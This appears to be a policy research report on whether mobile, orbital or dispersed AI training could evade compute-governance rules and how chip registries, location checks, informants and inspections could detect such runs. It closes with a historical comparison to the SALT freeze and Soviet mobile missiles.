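Putting computers on satellites avoids zoning boards and local grid operators, but not national governments. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. The state that registers a satellite also keeps jurisdiction over it. SpaceX needed a federal licence for Starmind, and IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* reports that the company must file another application before it can use orbits above 600 kilometres. Congress could make limits on training a condition of such licences.

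American oversight is poorly organised for this, since Brookings finds it split among several agencies. Biden's reporting requirement would have missed a cluster spread over a thousand satellites, because it counted only computers in a single data centre as a cluster. The draft treaty would count the satellites together, but its inspectors couldn't visit them, so its members would probably have to ban large orbital clusters or monitor them remotely. No national rule would bind another country's satellites. China is already developing an orbital computing network, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, according to the University of Virginia's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures*.

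### Which forms could host a frontier run

The table shows how many units of each kind would power two training runs on H100s. The smaller run is the 16,384-chip example. The larger uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and would need about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed.

| Unit | Status | H100s per unit | Units for Llama 3.1-405B | Units for Grok 4 |
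|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-megawatt container | Armada's product | 710 | 23 | 205 |
| Stockton barge | Operating | 5,100 | 4 | 29 |
| Samsung Heavy barge | Planned | 39,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Mocean platform | Planned | 390 | 42 | 370 |
| Starmind satellite | Planned | 140 | 120 | 1,070 |

Of the mobile options, only containers could plausibly host a frontier run now. Crusoe's mining fleet had enough total power for the larger run, but its containers would have needed new chips, cooling and networks. To train efficiently, the owner would have to park about 200 containers together with a 205-megawatt power supply, which would effectively create a fixed site.

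A barge like Stockton's, if filled with H100s, could handle a smaller training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months. A small group of Samsung Heavy's barges would be large enough for frontier training, but these barges don't exist yet and would need a large grid connection. Satellites are suitable only for experiments.

### Whether anyone has chosen mobility to avoid a rule

Several companies advertise freedom from local rules. Armada lists "Avoiding permitting restrictions" among the advantages of its containers, and SpaceX has promoted orbit as a way to escape the backlash against data centres. Rob DeMillo, who runs the orbital computing company Sophia Space, told The Washington Times that there are no disputes over land or its licensing in space. These pitches are about building permits, neighbours and electricity. There is no public evidence that anyone has put computers in a container,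 on a barge or in orbit to avoid a limit on AI training.

The Texas barge doesn't look like a response to the state's pause on data centres either. According to TechRadar's *This floating data center ship could power future AI systems offshore*, Samsung and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in October 2025 that covered floating data centres. The pause came ten months later. The barge would also use the local grid, so a freeze on grid connections could stop it as easily as a data centre on land.

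Short pauses in permitting are unlikely to push companies offshore. Giella (2026), in *Texas may get world's largest floating data center*, reports that a Texas moratorium on environmental permits for data centres lapsed in November, while the barge isn't due until 2028. A company that can't wait has easier options, such as an ordinary building on military land, which would get round a state or city ban. The US Army has chosen bases in Texas and Utah for large data centres that private companies will build and run, and retired general John Hyten said the military might have to build on its own land if Colorado banned data centres.

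## Could dispersed or moving training be found?

A large data centre on an army base would be easy to see from space, but the army might refuse to let foreign inspectors in. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. The main difficulty with small or mobile sites is finding them. Satellite images and power records become much less useful for sites with fewer than about 10,000 chips, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on records of who holds the chips and on people willing to report what they know.

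### What satellites and power records reveal

From outside, a data centre looks much like a warehouse except for its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how this equipment and power use change with the size of the site.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power use | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Bitcoin mines and factories, judging by power use alone |
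| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has so much cooling for its size. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The draft treaty's limit is lower still, at 16 H100s, which draw about 22 kilowatts with cooling. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same equipment, and taking them requires access to the country's airspace.

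The figure of 10,000 rests on one study, in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller sites. Four sites are too few to establish how small a site must be to escape detection, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. They also warn that inspectors can't rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively hiding it.

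Power records provide separate evidence, because a data centre uses about the same amount of electricity day and night. But inspectors need the utility's cooperation, and many other customers also use power steadily. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Even a 1% rate would be a problem, because inspectors screening a million businesses would have 10,000 false alarms to check.

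Even sites that are not dispersed will become harder to find as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips perform 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. After five years at that rate, a cluster with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about one megawatt.

Less is known about unusual sites. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated whether heat, sound or images would reveal an underwater data centre. But few companies have the experience to build such a site, and their staff could alert the authorities, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

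### Following the chips

A chip registry would work equally well for chips in one building, in a hundred buildings or in containers, because it would record each chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands. It would also have few manufacturers to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They expect a registry to work for new chips even with a low registration threshold.

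Existing chips are the weak point in detection. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres covers only large ones and accounts for just 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

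A hidden run might need far fewer chips than that. With connections of 100 megabits per second, the cheapest network that Rahman found for a run of 10^25 FLOP has 34 sites with 16 chips each, or 544 chips. A registry that covered 99.9% of the world's AI chips would still miss about 20,000. Rahman's largest run, which needs about 75,000 chips, would be much harder to equip. A nearly complete registry could therefore limit the size of a hidden run, but couldn't rule one out.

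A registry entry becomes wrong when someone moves the chip. Location checks would solve this by having the chip prove roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The time this takes sets a maximum distance, because the signal can't travel faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 400 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow the area further.

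Location checks identify only a region, so they would show that a container had moved from Texas to Utah, but probably not that it had moved across Houston. Rahman notes that authorities would also become suspicious if a large number of chips stopped responding to the checks.

Most chips now in use can't perform such a check securely, and Rahman says owners can't add it later unless the chips already have suitable firmware (built-in software). The gap will last until those chips are obsolete.

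The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, under which the Commerce Department would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some mechanism against diversion. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the options as inspections, statements by the company, and location signals from the chip.

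In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, an association member, had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has since announced that it will require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. According to Eastland, congressional leaders have agreed to attach the bill to the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act.

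Congress designed the bill to stop smuggling to China, so it wouldn't reveal a network of small sites inside the United States. But it would require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the March version describes on-site audits as "periodic", when they should be random or at very short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

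### Money, informants and surprise inspections

Financial investigators could look for large purchases of chips, servers and electrical equipment. Rahman thinks they would easily notice a private company in a market economy spending the $441 million needed for a hidden run on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B. They would be less likely to notice the $1.6 million needed to break the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues suggest that police pose as buyers or sellers of chips, as they do when investigating other illegal markets.

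A dispersed network's own staff may be the people most likely to expose it. Someone has to install and repair the machines at every site, so the number of people who could report the operation grows with the number of sites. Rahman recommends rewards similar to those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of any resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman would extend the idea to illegal training runs.

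In an April 2026 post for MIRI, Rahman wrote that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes and that it would be impossible to stop every technician from talking. But the largest network in his May paper has 4,706 nodes, and the one for 10^25 FLOP has only 34, few enough that a fairly small team could maintain them. An informant programme would also be of little use against another country's state project.

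Baker and colleagues include informants in a scheme with six largely independent "layers" of verification:

1. Security features inside chips record what the chips have done.
2. Devices on the cables between chips check the data that passes through.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, which inspectors compare with the work the owner has declared.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
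5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies collect information of their own.

The first three layers monitor chips that inspectors already know about, so they would work against a hidden network only if combined with a registry. They also need years of development and testing. The other three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of AI developers' work, which would leave fewer potential informants.

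This scheme uses satellite images, financial audits and inspections for undeclared clusters only as supplements. Baker and colleagues think dispersal weakens such inspections but that informants and checks on each chip's chain of custody could still work. If thousands of consumer devices were enough for a dangerous run, monitoring AI chips would no longer help, and inspectors would have to rely on information from people. The scheme is meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so Rahman's 544-chip network would be too small to fall under it.

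Short-notice inspections can confirm a suspicion, but they are a poor way to search. The New START nuclear treaty, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia each to make up to 18 such inspections a year of the other's facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drawing more than 100 kilowatts. Visiting them all at that rate would take at least 550 years, so inspectors would need leads from a registry, an informant or an intelligence agency. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors at declared data centres look for undeclared chips and compare the building with its plans.

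### Rahman's ratings

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them. The last column shows the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
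| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. His ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the top rating depends on location checks that most existing chips can't perform. None of the six rates better than "medium" against a state, so a government that signed a treaty would need several of them to have much confidence that a rival was complying.

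Rahman ranks chip tracking far above internet monitoring for finding split training runs, because such a run needs a lot of hardware but transfers little data. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see only its volume and route. A node in a run of 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second, while the average US connection can send 57 and receive 310, so the node's traffic needn't look unusual. Training in separate places also wastes computing, so the developer needs more chips than at a single site and has more purchases to account for.

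Bandwidth caps would do more to obstruct a private developer, but they would have to slow ordinary internet connections far below their current speeds. Rahman rejects them as politically unacceptable.

### Do more sites make discovery more likely?

A smaller site is harder to find, but a network of small sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If each of n sites has the same independent chance, p, of discovery during the run, the chance that inspectors find at least one is:

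1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody knows the real value of p. Suppose it is 0.5%, and take the networks that Rahman found for a run of 10^25 FLOP (34 sites) and for one the size of Llama 3.1-405B (625 sites):

34 sites: 1 − 0.995^34 ≈ 16%

625 sites: 1 − 0.995^625 ≈ 96%

The results depend heavily on the assumption about p. With a 0.1% chance per site, they fall to 3% and 47%.

The sites' chances of being found are also unlikely to be independent, because the sites share suppliers, software and staff. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of getting a useful lead, such as a supplier's records. They have a 5% chance of finding each site if they get the lead, and no chance if they don't. Each site's overall chance of being found is still 0.5%, but the chance of finding at least one of 625 sites is now only about 10%, roughly the chance of getting the lead. If inspectors get it, they will probably find about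 30 sites.

Finding one site may not stop the training run either. Rahman cautions that a regulator might be unable to prove that a node belongs to a larger network, and some training methods can continue after losing nodes. Closing one of 34 sites would remove 3% of the developer's computing, and closing one of 625 would remove less than 0.2%. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites at the same time. But he thinks a search of a single node could expose the rest. Inspectors would probably gain more from a technician who knows several addresses than from another isolated site.

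### The limit on memory

Rahman's work led MIRI to change the draft treaty's registration threshold. The original threshold was 16 H100-equivalents, which measured only computing speed. But some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are together slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280. A site with more memory can hold a larger model, which reduces the losses from splitting a training run.

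The amendment would require owners to register any cluster that is faster than 16 H100s or has more memory than they do (1,280 gigabytes). According to Rahman, the largest model that fits on an unregistered node would shrink from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would have to train a smaller model or split each copy of a larger one among several sites.

In his April post for MIRI, Rahman wrote that the amendment "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, but in his May paper he put the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. He doesn't explain the difference, though the two figures may refer to runs of different sizes. The $31 million run would cost about $46 million on the lower estimate and about $60 million on the higher one, and neither amount would deter a well-funded developer.

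The extra sites could matter more. Rahman estimates that an evader would need about five times as many nodes to get an equally good model. If that applied to the 34-site network, the evader would need 170 sites, and the chance of finding at least one would rise from 16% to 57% in the simple calculation above. The real increase might be smaller, because sites with fewer chips would be harder to notice.

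Rahman claims in his post that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole", but he concedes in his paper that evasion would still be possible. The amendment wouldn't affect the cheapest run in the paper, which breaks the treaty's training limit on a $1.6 million network of two nodes. Each node has 16 H100s, which is already within both limits.

### Rules on sites or rules on chips?

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both data centres and chips, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable under an international treaty because the chips all come from fewer than 20 factories. They doubt that inspectors could find every data centre that mattered. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes, and a government could probably hide several of them.

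Rules on sites also cover many computers not used for AI. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that non-AI work used more than 80% of data centres' electricity. Inspecting every large data centre would waste a lot of effort, and some hold classified government systems that no state would want foreigners to see.

A site rule has the advantage of hardly affecting people with small computers. A cap on megawatts doesn't restrict a university lab, and an official can check compliance without asking what the lab is working on. The draft treaty's chip rules apply much more widely. Rahman says they would impose little burden because they would exempt workstations with four to eight chips and standard eight-chip servers. But a university with three such servers would have 24 chips, and the treaty would require it to keep them in a monitored facility.

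Monitoring would become more burdensome if ordinary gaming hardware became useful for large training runs. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring consumers' computers would cause major privacy problems. They think governments could use informants or intelligence to detect an attempt to pool many such machines, which would be much less intrusive than registering everyone's graphics card.

Scher and Thiergart think monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic rules, because most companies obey the law. If a company openly spread a training run over several sites to get around a power cap, a regulator could require it to report the run.

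### Will monitoring still work in a few years?

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that training thresholds won't last. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. If the government raises it, more efficient models with dangerous abilities can fall below it. Training across several data centres (which he calls decentralised training, whoever owns them) adds another problem, because an evader who knows the threshold for customer checks can make each part small enough to avoid them. Ball fears that trying to control AI too tightly would lead developers to work in secret.

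Ball wrote this soon after the veto of SB 1047, a California bill that relied on a training threshold. He wasn't sure that a training run could span data centres with different owners or use different kinds of chips. Developers have since shown that both are possible, at least on a modest scale.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about decentralized training are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing to train a frontier model, even across many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who rent from several of them. The article argues that a hidden network would need large fibre projects, which would be easy to notice, but this argument is much weaker now that Covenant-72B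 has been trained over the internet. The argument about ownership is still strong for the largest runs, although the article warns that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

The ownership argument would be much weaker if a dangerous model took less computing to train, because far more organisations could then afford to train one. Suppose training one takes 10^26 FLOP today. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the same capability would take 10^25 FLOP after about two years and 10^24 after about four. Rahman's estimates imply that the cost of hardware for a hidden two-year run would fall from $3.8 billion to $31 million and then to $1.6 million. If algorithms became 50% more efficient each year, as Rahman assumes under a strict treaty, each tenfold drop in computing would take nearly six years instead of two.

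Barnett warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI in this way. He thinks the spread of untracked chips and advances in distributed training are hard to reverse, and progress in algorithms almost impossible. Chip-based monitoring may also arrive late. Ansari cites an estimate that security features that can measure a chip's work would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Location checks are closer to ready, but they would also mostly depend on new chips.

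Barnett says nobody can tell in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, so he wants governments to act before they are sure they need to. He recommends tracking existing chips, requiring tamper-resistant location checks on new ones and keeping chip production in a few countries. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large cloud providers. That would keep more AI chips in large data centres, where inspectors could find them.

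## Did the 1972 freeze on fixed missile launchers produce mobile missiles?

Arms-control officials faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when satellites could count large fixed missile launchers but might miss mobile ones. In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop building fixed launchers for their longest-range land-based missiles. The agreement left out mobile launchers on land, and by 1990 the Soviet Union had more than 300 of them. The freeze probably wasn't the main cause, because Soviet engineers had begun work on mobile missiles years earlier, and the Soviet Union deployed most of them only after a later agreement had covered mobile launchers too. The freeze may have done more to encourage both countries to put more warheads on each missile instead of adding launchers.

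### What the freeze covered

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile that can fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1972, most ICBMs stood in silos, which are reinforced shafts in the ground. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)* by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. The first round ended on 26 May 1972 with the ABM Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and a five-year Interim Agreement on the missiles themselves.

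Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972; Federation of American Scientists' copy) prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build "additional fixed land-based" ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States then had 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including some under construction, according to the commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021). Both countries could finish launchers they had already started and put newer missiles in old silos. They could enlarge a silo by no more than 10–15%, and they couldn't relocate one, because the new silo would have counted as an addition.

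The agreement did not provide for inspectors. Each country relied mainly on its satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. This worked well for silos, which take months to dig and cannot be moved.

The United States also wanted to ban land-based mobile ICBMs because limits on them would be hard to verify. The Soviet delegation replied that neither country had any, so there was nothing to freeze, and it opposed banning them in a later agreement too. On 20 May, the Americans withdrew their proposal to reach a deal. They declared instead that they would consider any deployment of land-based mobile ICBMs during the agreement "inconsistent with the objectives of that Agreement". The Soviet Union didn't endorse this statement, so it wasn't bound by it.

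President Nixon raised the subject once more at the Moscow summit, but only to drop it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records him telling Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that some Americans thought the Soviet Union already had mobile missiles. Brezhnev replied, "We've got plenty, haven't you seen them rolling around the Kremlin?"

The agreement was designed to encourage one move to mobile launchers, from land to submarines. The Soviet Union could add 210 submarine missile launchers, going from 740 to 950, if it retired the same number of old launchers on land or on older submarines. The United States could go from 656 to 710 by retiring 54 old ICBMs. The Soviet Union used this option and retired about 210 old ICBM launchers. Unlike mobile missiles on land, submarine missiles counted towards a ceiling, so this shift did not increase the total number of launchers.

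### Mobile missiles before and after 1972

Both countries had considered mobile ICBMs long before SALT. The US Air Force tested trains for its Minuteman missile in 1960, but the government cancelled the project the next year. In August 1965, the Soviet Union approved developing the SS-X-15, an ICBM carried on a tracked vehicle. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Soviet Union halted the project in October 1969 without deploying the missile.

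By then a replacement was under way. The Soviet government had ordered the SS-16 on 10 July 1969, four months before SALT began, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Temp-2S, 15Ž42, RS-14, SS-16 Sinner*, an entry in an online military encyclopedia, dates its first flight tests to early 1972. The Soviet negotiators were right that neither country had deployed a mobile ICBM, but their own was at or near the testing stage. They probably kept mobile missiles out of the agreement to protect this programme, in which case the gap in the agreement would be a result of the programme rather than its cause.

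| Missile | Development began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SS-X-15 (Soviet, road) | 1965 | Cancelled in 1969 |
| SS-16 (Soviet, road) | 1969 | Reportedly on duty from February 1976, but never formally adopted |
| SS-20 (Soviet, road, shorter range) | Early 1970s | In service from 1976, with about 400 deployed by 1987 |
| MX (American, shelters) | Early 1970s | Mobile plan cancelled in 1981; 50 missiles placed in silos |
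| SS-25 (Soviet, road) | 1977 | In service from 1985, with 288 launchers by 1990 |
| SS-24 (Soviet, rail and silo) | Rail project in 1969, by Russian accounts | On trains from 1987, with 33 rail launchers by 1990 |

If the February 1976 date is correct, the Soviet Union put mobile ICBMs on duty while the Interim Agreement was in force. It ignored the American statement but didn't breach the agreement's text. It deployed only a small number, probably a few dozen at one site. A country that wanted to use mobile missiles to get round the freeze could have built many more in those five years.

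It is less clear that the freeze led to the SS-20. This missile used two of the SS-16's three stages and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres. The freeze covered only missiles able to fly between the two countries, a range that the later SALT II treaty put at more than 5,500 kilometres (Federation of American Scientists' copy). The SS-20 was therefore exempt both because it was mobile and because its range was too short. But it mainly replaced ageing missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, which the Soviet Union would have needed to modernise anyway. The freeze might have made the SS-20 more attractive, but the missile's development can be explained without it.

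### SALT II closes the gap

Mobile missiles counted toward the limits in the second round of talks. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the two leaders agreed on a framework at Vladivostok in 1974 that allowed each country a total of 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers. The framework also kept the ban on new fixed ICBM launchers.

The SALT II treaty followed in June 1979. A protocol to it would have banned deploying mobile ICBMs, or flight-testing them from mobile launchers, until the end of 1981. After that, mobile ICBMs would count towards the same totals as missiles in silos, under an agreed statement that the National Academies reproduces. The treaty also banned the SS-16 outright, because it was so similar to the SS-20 that an SS-20 launcher might have been able to fire it. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both governments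 said they would observe its main limits. President Reagan abandoned that policy in 1986.

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25 in 1985, while those limits still applied. It had to retire an older launcher for each new mobile one to stay within the total, so mobile launchers didn't give it extra missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *RT-2PM* describes the SS-25 as a replacement for the SS-11, a silo-based missile. The Soviet Union didn't deploy mobile ICBMs in large numbers in the 1970s, when their launchers weren't counted, but did so once they were. This suggests that avoiding the limits wasn't the main attraction of mobile missiles.

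Technical problems might explain some of the delay. According to the same page, the SS-25 followed almost two decades of failed attempts by several design bureaus, so the Soviet Union may have wanted a large mobile force earlier and been unable to build a satisfactory one. But this also means the attempts began in about 1965, well before the 1972 freeze.

SALT II influenced how the Soviet Union described its missiles. The treaty allowed each country one new type of ICBM, and the Soviet Union used its allowance for the SS-24. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the Soviet Union presented the SS-25 as a version of an older silo-based missile, although the design came from the SS-16. The US government rejected that description and accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. The limit on new types is unlikely to explain the decision to build a mobile missile, because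 work on the SS-25 began in 1977, two years before the treaty was signed.

### Why a missile would need to move

Mobile missiles are an expensive way to add warheads. The Federation of American Scientists says that mobile ICBMs need far more maintenance staff than fixed ones and cost significantly more to run. Their advantage is that they are harder for an enemy to locate and target.

That became more important as missiles became more accurate. Engineers describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, its chance of success is roughly:

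P = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

Suppose R is 300 metres. A warhead with a CEP of 600 metres has a 16% chance of landing within R. The chance rises to 50% with a CEP of 300 metres and 94% with a CEP of 150 metres. R grows with the cube root of the explosion's energy, so halving the CEP raises the chance as much as increasing the energy eightfold.

Accuracy is much less useful against a moving target. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 500 SS-25s might need about 190,000 square kilometres to disperse. A warhead that destroyed every launcher within 3 kilometres would cover about 28 square kilometres, so an attacker who didn't know where the launchers were would need some 6,700 warheads to cover the whole area. Attacking 500 silos with two accurate warheads each would take only 1,000.

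The Defense Department's history *SALT II* describes fears among American officials that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with multiple warheads could destroy most of the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. But in 1972, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a successful strike with the existing Soviet heavy missile would be extremely difficult or impossible, and the Air Force considered the danger grossly exaggerated.

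This fear led directly to the MX plan. In 1979, President Carter proposed to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, so that the Soviet Union would have to attack every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles. President Reagan cancelled the plan two years later, after strong local opposition, and put 50 of the missiles in existing silos.

SALT's limit on fixed launchers probably affected the plan's design, although the fear of attack came first. Digging thousands of extra silos and hiding 200 missiles among them would have been simpler, but each silo would have looked like a new fixed launcher, which both agreements banned. The Air Force instead designed a transportable launcher that could move between horizontal shelters, with openings in the roofs so that satellites could count the missiles.

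The evidence about Soviet motives is thinner, at least for the early years. At a session in April 1970, recorded in the National Security Archive's *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov complained that some people argued as if fixed launchers with known coordinates were the only weapons. He mentioned submarines, and early-warning systems that might let a country fire its missiles before the enemy's arrived. He didn't suggest moving ICBMs around on land.

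American missiles also posed only a limited threat to Soviet silos when the SS-16 programme began. As late as 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger complained that the Poseidon submarine missile was too weak and inaccurate to destroy them. But Soviet designers could see that accuracy was improving, and a new ICBM takes years to develop. By the time the SS-25 entered service, American missiles were much more accurate, so there was more reason to protect it. The need to survive an attack explains the mobile programmes better than the freeze does, because it would have been a reason to build them with or without an agreement.

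### More warheads on each missile

The Interim Agreement limited launchers but not warheads. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each of which can strike a different target. By deploying MIRVs, either side could add warheads to its arsenal without building more silos.

MIRVs also made it more attractive to attack first. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it attacks. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all 1,000 missiles to destroy about 800 silos. With ten per missile, it could fire two warheads at every silo using only 200 missiles, destroy about 960 silos and have 800 missiles left. The growth in warheads made silos more vulnerable and gave both countries another reason to want mobile missiles.

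The Soviet ICBM force changed greatly. The 1990 figures below come from data the two governments exchanged for a later treaty, START I.

| Soviet ICBMs | 1972 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed launchers | 1,618 | 1,077 |
| Mobile launchers | 0 | 321 |
| Warheads | About 1,600 | 6,612 |

In 1990, Soviet missiles on mobile launchers carried 618 warheads, or 9% of those on land-based missiles. Missiles in silos carried nearly 6,000, an average of between five and six each. The Soviet Union had gained far more by putting better missiles in existing silos than by putting missiles on lorries and trains.

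But MIRVs did not begin as a response to the freeze. The United States put its first MIRVed Minuteman missiles into service in 1970, two years before the freeze. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared by the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, says that the programme would increase the number of Minuteman warheads from 1,100 to 2,100. The notes also say that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers. The freeze therefore did not block any planned American silos, and the United States would have added the warheads anyway.

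The notes explicitly describe a deal that would stop part of the Soviet effort while the United States continued its own. Negotiators often exclude weapons their own side already plans to build, so later growth in an unrestricted weapon is weak evidence that the restriction caused that growth.

The Soviet case is less certain. According to the Pentagon history, the Soviet Union was already developing several new ICBMs by May 1972, and it had good reason to copy American MIRVs. But it had also been adding launchers quickly in the late 1960s, so without a freeze it might have built more silos and put fewer warheads in each. Kissinger's office admitted that it didn't know whether the Soviet Union had intended to go above 1,618 launchers, so nobody can say how much of the later growth in warheads made up for silos that the freeze prevented.

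At the summit, Brezhnev pointed out the risk of such a substitution. He told Nixon that if the agreement allowed "replacement" as well as modernisation, military men would ask for more powerful missiles and the factories would work at full speed. Kissinger replied that both delegations had accepted the word long before, and Brezhnev let it stay. In a later conversation, also in the State Department's records, Brezhnev defended Soviet MIRVs as an improvement that the agreement allowed.

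The Pentagon history goes further and says that SALT made the arms race worse, because it left MIRVs unlimited and explicitly allowed modernisation. That doesn't prove SALT made it worse, because without an agreement a country could have modernised its missiles and built more launchers as well. The briefing notes estimated that the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, compared with the agreement's limit of 62.

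Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, evidently by Kissinger, argues the opposite. Some American officials had wanted to limit the Soviet Union to 360 MIRVed ICBMs. Without an agreement on MIRVs, the Soviet Union later had more than 1,000 MIRVed missiles, a level the administration had thought intolerable in 1974. Kissinger had an interest in defending SALT, but he is right that the limits that did exist can't be blamed for a failure to limit something else.

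The two countries discussed limiting MIRVs before 1972. According to the briefing notes, the United States proposed restricting testing and deployment, while the Soviet Union wanted to restrict production and deployment and rejected on-site inspections. The Soviet Union was to blame for the failure, according to the notes. But an American interviewed by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, recalled senior Soviet officials saying they believed their government would have accepted a ban on tests, even though the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. Satellites and other sensors can observe missile tests much more easily than they can count warheads inside a missile, so a test ban may have been the last good opportunity to prevent the substitution.

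The ABM Treaty should have weakened one reason for MIRVs, which was to overwhelm missile defences. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Kissinger telling Congress that limits on defences would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. But by then MIRVs were ready, and military planners had found other uses for them.

### The search for Iraqi Scuds

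The Gulf War of 1991 showed how hard it can be to find mobile launchers whose owner wants to hide them. Iraq fired about 88 modified Scuds, missiles with a much shorter range than ICBMs, mostly at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Crews hid their launchers under bridges and in buildings, drove out to fire and left within minutes. They also used decoys.

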